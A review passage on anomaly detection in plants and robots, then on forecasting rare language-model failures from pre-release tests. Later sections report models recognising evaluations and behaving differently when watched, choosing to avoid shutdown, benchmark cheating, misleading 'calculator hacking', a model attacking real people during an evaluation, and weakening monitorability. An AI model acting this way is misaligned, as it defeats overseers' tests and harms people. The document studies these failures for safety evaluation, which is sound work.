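### Attacks left out of training

*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a detector trained on attacks as well as normal operation learns to recognize attacks in general. The data were 274,628 network messages from a small gas pipeline system, about 22% of them from 35 types of attack. The researchers took three published classifiers that detected most attacks well, removed one category of attack at a time from the training data, and measured how much of that category the classifiers still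 detected.

A random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2% on commands that changed the controller's parameters. A neural network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3% on commands that changed the state of devices. Both models still detected almost every attack in a category that used message codes absent from normal traffic.

The classifiers could detect a new attack if it broke an obvious pattern. Two attacks that sent absurd pressure readings, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, were easy to catch without training examples of them. A similar attack that sent plausible readings, such as 7.52, was much harder to catch. A false reading within the normal range may be more dangerous than an absurd one, because a controller or an operator is more likely to act on it.

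Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly learned signatures of particular attacks. Training on normal data alone avoids this problem, but they cite earlier work in which detectors trained this way generally missed more attacks and raised more false alarms.

### From simulators to working plants

Researchers have begun to fix the false-alarm rate in advance and to test detectors on records from real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real liquid-sodium facility. Blakely altered normal recordings from both in the same ways, such as making a sensor drift or a flow oscillate, and allowed false alarms on 0.1% of readings. The altered values were far from normal operation but within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not have gone off.

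On the simulator, the classical detectors caught every case of six of the seven disturbances, while the neural networks caught at least 89% of cases for only two disturbances. Detection rates were lower on the real facility, by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks again did worst. The detectors ranked similarly in both settings, so a simulator may help a plant choose a detector even if it does not show how many faults that detector will catch. Because Blakely edited recordings instead of disturbing the equipment, the test cannot show which disturbances would have caused harm.

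Blakely describes a broader benchmark by Hartung and others, which tested 30 methods on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and two pilot plants. Average scores on the pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may still be too high. With a reading every five seconds, it produces about 17 false alarms a day. A limit at the 99th percentile produces about 173, though many would come from consecutive readings in the same episode. Large language models have not solved this problem. Help Net Security reports that one produced near-constant alerts on most parts of the SWaT process, which made any real attacks hard to pick out.

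### Healthy machines with short histories

A newly installed machine has run under few of the conditions it will eventually operate in, so much of its healthy operation will be unfamiliar. Michau and Fink (2019), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*, measured this on 112 gas turbines observed for about a year. In 12 of them, a stator vane, a fixed blade that redirects air in the compressor, failed. Michau and Fink trained a one-class detector for each of the 12 and called it valid if it detected the fault and raised false alarms on no more than about 15% of healthy readings.

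| Training data | Valid detectors, of 12 | False alarms, turbine 4 | Turbine 11 | Turbine 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First two months | 4 | 42.6% | 36.2% | 68.6% |
| Two months, then fortnightly updates | 7 | 0.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| First nine months | 8 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Two months, plus a year from another turbine | 10 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

With two months of data, seven of the eight invalid detectors failed because of false alarms and one because it missed the fault. Waiting nine months helped most turbines, but not turbine 12, whose later healthy readings all set off the alarm. The best approach used healthy data from another turbine, after a neural network transformed both turbines' readings to make them hard to tell apart.

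Even ten valid detectors may overstate the method's success. A fault counted as detected if at least one reading taken after experts had found the fault crossed the limit, and each turbine had between 10 and 1,000 readings from that period. A detector that raised alarms at random on 15% of readings would pass this test about 80% of the time with ten independent readings, and almost certainly with 1,000. Choosing which turbine to borrow from was also difficult. With the best partner for each turbine, the method would have detected all 12 faults with false alarms on at most 1.3% of readings, but Michau and Fink could identify those partners only from the results.

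*Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better acceptance of new machines. Its model trained on early, healthy stretches from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of jet engines that run until they fail. With an alarm limit at the 95th percentile of healthy scores, the model accepted 93 to 97% of healthy stretches from engines it had not trained on. Those engines ran under familiar operating conditions, which probably explains much of the difference from the turbines.

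In the same study, a simple distance from the normal average, closely related to *T*², had an AUROC of 0.9995 on engines with one operating condition and one type of fault. On engines with six conditions and two types of fault, its AUROC was 0.497, no better than chance, because ordinary changes in conditions increased the distance and were mistaken for wear.

Nie and colleagues also tried using a few abnormal examples to set the alarm limit. The table shows the share of abnormal stretches detected. A stretch counts as abnormal if the engine had at most 30 cycles left.

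| Abnormal examples used | One condition, one fault type | Six conditions, one fault type | Six conditions, two fault types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98.8% | 53.8% | 91.3% |
| One | 62.3% | 35.5% | 43.7% |
| Two | 26.3% | 23.0% | 42.5% |
| All available | 98.7% | 95.8% | 97.7% |

Using one or two abnormal examples to set the limit made detection much worse, probably because many limits separate those examples from healthy stretches equally well. On the simplest engines, early stretches scored −0.15 on average and late ones scored 46.6. If the only abnormal example scores 46, a limit of 40 separates it perfectly from the healthy data but misses milder cases that score below 40. To avoid missed failures, an engineer should choose the lowest limit that gives a tolerable number of false alarms, and use a few failures only to check it.

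The comparison has two weaknesses. Nie and colleagues say that the examples changed only the limit, but the AUROC, which does not depend on the limit, changed too. The AUROC values match their results for other weightings of the score's three parts, so the score itself apparently changed. The test also left out engines with 30 to 125 cycles remaining, the range where healthy and abnormal operation are hardest to distinguish.

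### Robots that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

A safety filter monitors a robot's planned actions and replaces them with safer ones when it predicts a failure. UNISafe, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, treats unfamiliar states as failures to avoid. Several networks predict what will happen next, and UNISafe marks a state as unfamiliar when their predictions differ widely.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compared UNISafe with other filters on a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the camera images or changed the time between predictions, UNISafe had the fewest failures. But the arm often stalled, because UNISafe kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and handing control to a backup controller that could not return the arm to familiar states.

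Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and assumes the worst outcome consistent with recent errors. Under these changes, it completed the task more often than UNISafe but failed somewhat more often. Cao and Bansal argue that a stalled robot can at least try again, which is reasonable for a robot arm near a vase. But in a chemical plant, stopping can be dangerous, as it was when the batch in the AIChE accident cooled too far.

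UNISafe also missed real danger. In another simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car's training data contained no slippery areas, and the networks all made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. All the filters had learned from failed runs as well as safe ones.

Examples of failure can help a robot distinguish harmless novelty from danger. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that reads gauges. A partly hidden gauge can produce a wrong reading, which is dangerous, while glare only prevents a reading. A detector trained on successes alone would reject both. The researchers trained a second model on 14 videos of known failures and treated a case as new only if it looked unlike both successes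 and known failures. With the best practical settings, the system correctly labelled about 91% of successes, known failures and new cases. However, the researchers compared settings on the test videos, and with a slightly higher threshold the figure for successes fell to 76%.

### What a plant would have to record

To find out whether unfamiliar operation is dangerous at a particular plant, engineers need to judge danger separately from the monitor's score. They could keep the alarm limit constant for a year, review every alarm and a random sample of periods without alarms, and record whether a safety margin, such as spare cooling, had shrunk in each case. They need the sample because a controller may be masking a fault during some of the periods without alarms. The year should include start-ups, product changes, cleaning and sensor replacements, since these produce most of the unfamiliar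 but harmless operation.

Suppose the plant has 200 harmless changes and two dangerous faults in that year. A monitor that raises an alarm for all of them detects every fault, but only 1% of its alarms indicate danger. Two faults are too few to estimate how many it would miss, so the engineers would need to add faults in a simulator or a test rig. These tests should run with the controllers on and nobody intervening, to record whether each fault leads to failure and how long before failure the alarm comes. Public data can help engineers choose a method, but there is little of it. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) says that the Tennessee Eastman data had until then been the only larger dataset for chemical processes.

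The engineers should also compare the monitor with a simple forecast of the margin. *OperAItor* includes one, which divides the distance to a protective limit by the current rate of approach. The unfamiliarity alarm is worth its interruptions if it catches faults that this forecast misses, such as a stuck valve, early enough for someone to act.

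## Whether clean tests of language models forecast rare failures in use

Suppose a developer tests a language model on a thousand queries before release, and every reply is acceptable. By the rule of three, the failure rate on queries like these is probably below 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that limit still allows three million failures a day. A true rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day, yet a thousand-query test would find none 99.9% of the time.

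Real use can also differ from the test in kind. People ask things the testers did not think of, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Statistical methods have made progress on the problem of scale, but most assume that test and use are otherwise alike.

### A margin behind each clean reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that it computes. The same query can therefore get a good reply a thousand times and a bad one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a bad reply the query's elicitation probability. A developer can often calculate it without the model ever giving the bad reply, because the probability of a particular sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the developer can look up.

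For example, a shop's assistant should always answer in English, so a reply that begins with "Bonjour" is a failure. All thousand test queries get English replies, but the probability of "Bonjour" is about 1 in 3,000 for the worst query and 1 in 9 million for the tenth worst. These probabilities can support a forecast of failures in use.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score that rises with *p*:

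*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

They assume that the scores have the light kind of tail, with a shape parameter of zero. The logarithm of the share *S* of queries that score above *ψ* then follows a straight line at the high end:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

where *a* is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. Among *n* queries, the worst one should score about as high as the level that a share 1/*n* of queries exceeds, which gives

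*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

In the example, −log *p* is 16 for the tenth-worst query and 8 for the worst, so their scores are −2.77 and −2.08. If the other eight lie on the line between them, *a* is −3.32 and *b* is −13.8. For 100,000 queries, the formula gives a score of −0.69, or a probability of about 14%. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −log *p*, from 16 to 8 to 4 to 2. If every query gets one reply, the chance of at least one "Bonjour" rises from about 1 in 2,400 in the test to slightly more than half in 100,000 queries.

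The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. If the ten probabilities had run from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 3,000, the predicted probability for the worst of 100,000 queries would have been 3% instead of 14%. The forecast would have been lower even though the tenth-worst query was riskier, because the risk would have risen less steeply from one query to the next.

This method uses −log *p* in addition to safe-only labels. Like the spare cooling capacity in the reactor with mineral scale, −log *p* is a margin, since it reaches zero when a bad reply is certain. The developer can read it for every query, but someone who sees only the text of the replies cannot.

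### How well the line held

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, then measured how likely other models were to respond with one particular sentence of instructions. They forecast the worst query in a large set from a small set, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024.

Extending the line from 900 queries to 90,000 gave forecasts within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the worst-query tests on these substances, the figure was 72%. The tail method, which uses only the ten highest scores, forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit to all the scores. It was more accurate than the log-normal fit, and also much safer, because underestimates are the dangerous errors.

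The forecasts were off by about 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. An operator would not know in advance which group a forecast belonged to, and the method gives no uncertainty interval.

The probability of one sentence can also be the wrong margin. The shop's assistant might begin with "Salut" instead, and a developer who tracked only "Bonjour" would not notice. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted the replies that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail in more than half of its replies. But this version requires failures during testing, because a query that never fails in 100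 replies gets an estimated probability of zero. When fewer than ten queries had produced a failure, they drew 500 replies per query.

Another experiment used ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse. The researchers generated 100,000 descriptions of an assistant's role, such as helping with sales or medicine. They measured how often each one led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a harmful option, such as avoiding being shut down, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no role in the test set had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

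The large sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody can check the result in the laboratory because that would take a billion queries.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

More recent work measures the small probabilities better instead of extrapolating from them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

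| Model | Single most likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single reply per request would make the middle three models look almost equally safe. Drawing 10,000 replies reveals large differences between them, but it takes a lot of compute.

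Importance sampling reduces the cost. The researchers make a less safe copy of the model, draw replies *x* from the copy, and correct for the difference. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a reply under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the copy, the estimated failure rate is the average of

*h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one. Suppose the copy greets customers in French 10% of the time, and each French reply is a thousand times less likely under the original. The original's failure rate is then 10% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the copy contain about 50 failures to base this on, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

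Angell and colleagues make the copy by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference to its activity while it writes. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The copy has to fail in the same ways as the original, though. If the copy usually fails in French and the original in Spanish, a modest sample will probably give too low an estimate.

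Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this construction needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to find. Their method instead adjusts the copy's weights to make the failure more likely, guided by a mathematical measure of progress toward it. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the tests where they could best verify the answer, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. A developer still has to know which failure to look for and how to measure progress toward it. The models tested were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

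Both methods estimate the risk for one query at a time, and that risk can depend heavily on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk of the rephrased version by a factor of 300 million.

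They then used estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%. This gives the approach of Jones and colleagues some support on other models and with a better measure of harm. But it is a much easier test of extrapolation, because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the measured set. The split was also random, so most unseen requests probably closely resembled some already measured.

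### Climbing toward severe failures

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It searches for failures that vary by degree, such as replies that are far too long.

In one test, the researchers wanted to know how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens. They kept the prompts behind those replies and varied them to get a new set that all passed 492 tokens. The longest tenth of this set passed 1,022, and the longest tenth of the next set passed 2,243. In the fourth set, about 23% of replies reached 6,000. Multiplying the shares gives

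0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

or about 1 in 4,300. The search took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced fewer than one such reply on average. For GPT-5.4, the method estimated that 1.3% of prompts led to at least 20,000 tokens, and in nearly every case hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance before any answer appeared.

These prompts were random strings of tokens, which few customers would type, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones. Generating the strings with a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the failures occur in use.

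Predicting a failure this way also requires intermediate steps between safe behavior and the failure. A reply of 2,000 tokens is partway to one of 6,000, but an agent that has not deleted a database may show no sign of being close to doing so. Such a failure resembles that of the cliff reactor, whose readings during safe operation show no trend toward failure.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take real conversations with a model already in use, remove the last reply, and have a new model write its own. Another model grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers check after release by grading real conversations the same way.

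The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results used to check them. Across three of the releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well as the simulation, which was better for 11 of the 20 kinds but not on the overall score. The simulation did better when rates changed, beating the naive forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the releases, it also predicted the direction of such changes 92% of the time for prohibited content, compared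 with 54% for a conventional test built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real environment. They suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies were generated through a different software pipeline from the one that serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect replica of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

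Tools are a harder problem because their responses can depend on files and services outside the conversation. For agents that write code, the researchers had one language model imitate the tools and asked a second to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the first model had no additional information, its imitation fooled the second 11.6% of the time. When it also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

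Simulation still finds only failures common enough to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would occur about a hundred times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the simulation alongside its other pre-release checks.

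### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they leave adaptive users to later work. But a person who wants a forbidden answer can respond to a refusal by keeping the wording that came closest and varying it, much as RARETRAP does, so their queries are not independent. In the Claude Sonnet test, this kind of selection raised the share of prompts that caused the failure from 0.02% to 23% without any change to the model. A forecast based on independent queries could therefore be accurate for such queries and still be far too low for persistent users.

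Ordinary users also change, bringing new tasks when a model becomes more capable, and old conversations contain no examples of those tasks. Forecasts made by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In that comparison, the older data made the forecasts worse but not useless. However, the comparison covered only chats, and the behavior of agents with new tools could differ more from past data.

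### Models that notice the test

A test can also differ from real use because the model detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates on three measures of test awareness all within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

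A developer could look for signs of this awareness in what the model writes. Developers typically have one AI model monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

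Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 95% of test cases and never fails in those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate in the test is 0.05%. If it never suspects a test in real use, it fails there 1% of the time, which is 20 times the test rate. More test queries would only measure the 0.05% more precisely. Fitting a tail to the elicitation probabilities would not help either, since those probabilities also come from the test. As with the two reactors, a model that behaves the same everywhere and one that behaves worse only in use can produce identical test records.

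The evidence is mixed, however, on whether noticing a test changes a model's behavior. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A correct description shifted the results substantially in one direction, and an incorrect one shifted them in the other.

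*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment that added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, but it suggests that a result from one model may not hold for the next.

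A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by always raising the estimated failure rate.

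Measuring how often test awareness affects a model's choices does not show how to correct the test results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous.

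### A comparison after release

Only counts from real use can show whether these forecasts work. To test them, a developer would publish a predicted rate for each kind of failure before release, with an interval, from each of three methods: a fitted tail, a replay of recent conversations, and a forecast that nothing will change. After release, the same graders would count failures in a random sample of real conversations. Williams and colleagues have done much of this for fairly common failures. Fitted tails have yet to be tested this way at the scale for which Jones and colleagues designed them.

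Counting failures would require grading a very large number of conversations. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a million graded conversations will contain about ten, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. A failure that occurs once in 10 million requires 100 million conversations for the same precision. A filter that uses little compute could select suspicious conversations for careful grading, but someone would need to know how many failures it misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations would not be enough, because even if 300,000 of them contained no failures, the failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be 1 in 100,000. The developer could instead estimate how many failures the filter misses by running it on failures obtained from a less safe copy of the model or a stepwise search.

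The comparison should also identify the cause of any error. The developer can replay post-release conversations through the same model under test conditions. If the replay's failure rate differs from the rate in use, the test is changing the model's behavior or failing to reproduce the real environment. If the two rates agree at first but the rate in use climbs over the following months, users are probably adapting. If neither happens and the fitted tail is still wrong, the straight line did not continue beyond the test data.

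Testing these forecasts would require several releases, including some in which failure rates change a lot, because the naive forecast is hard to beat when little changes. Each count of failures would also need to cover a fixed period. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system after release.
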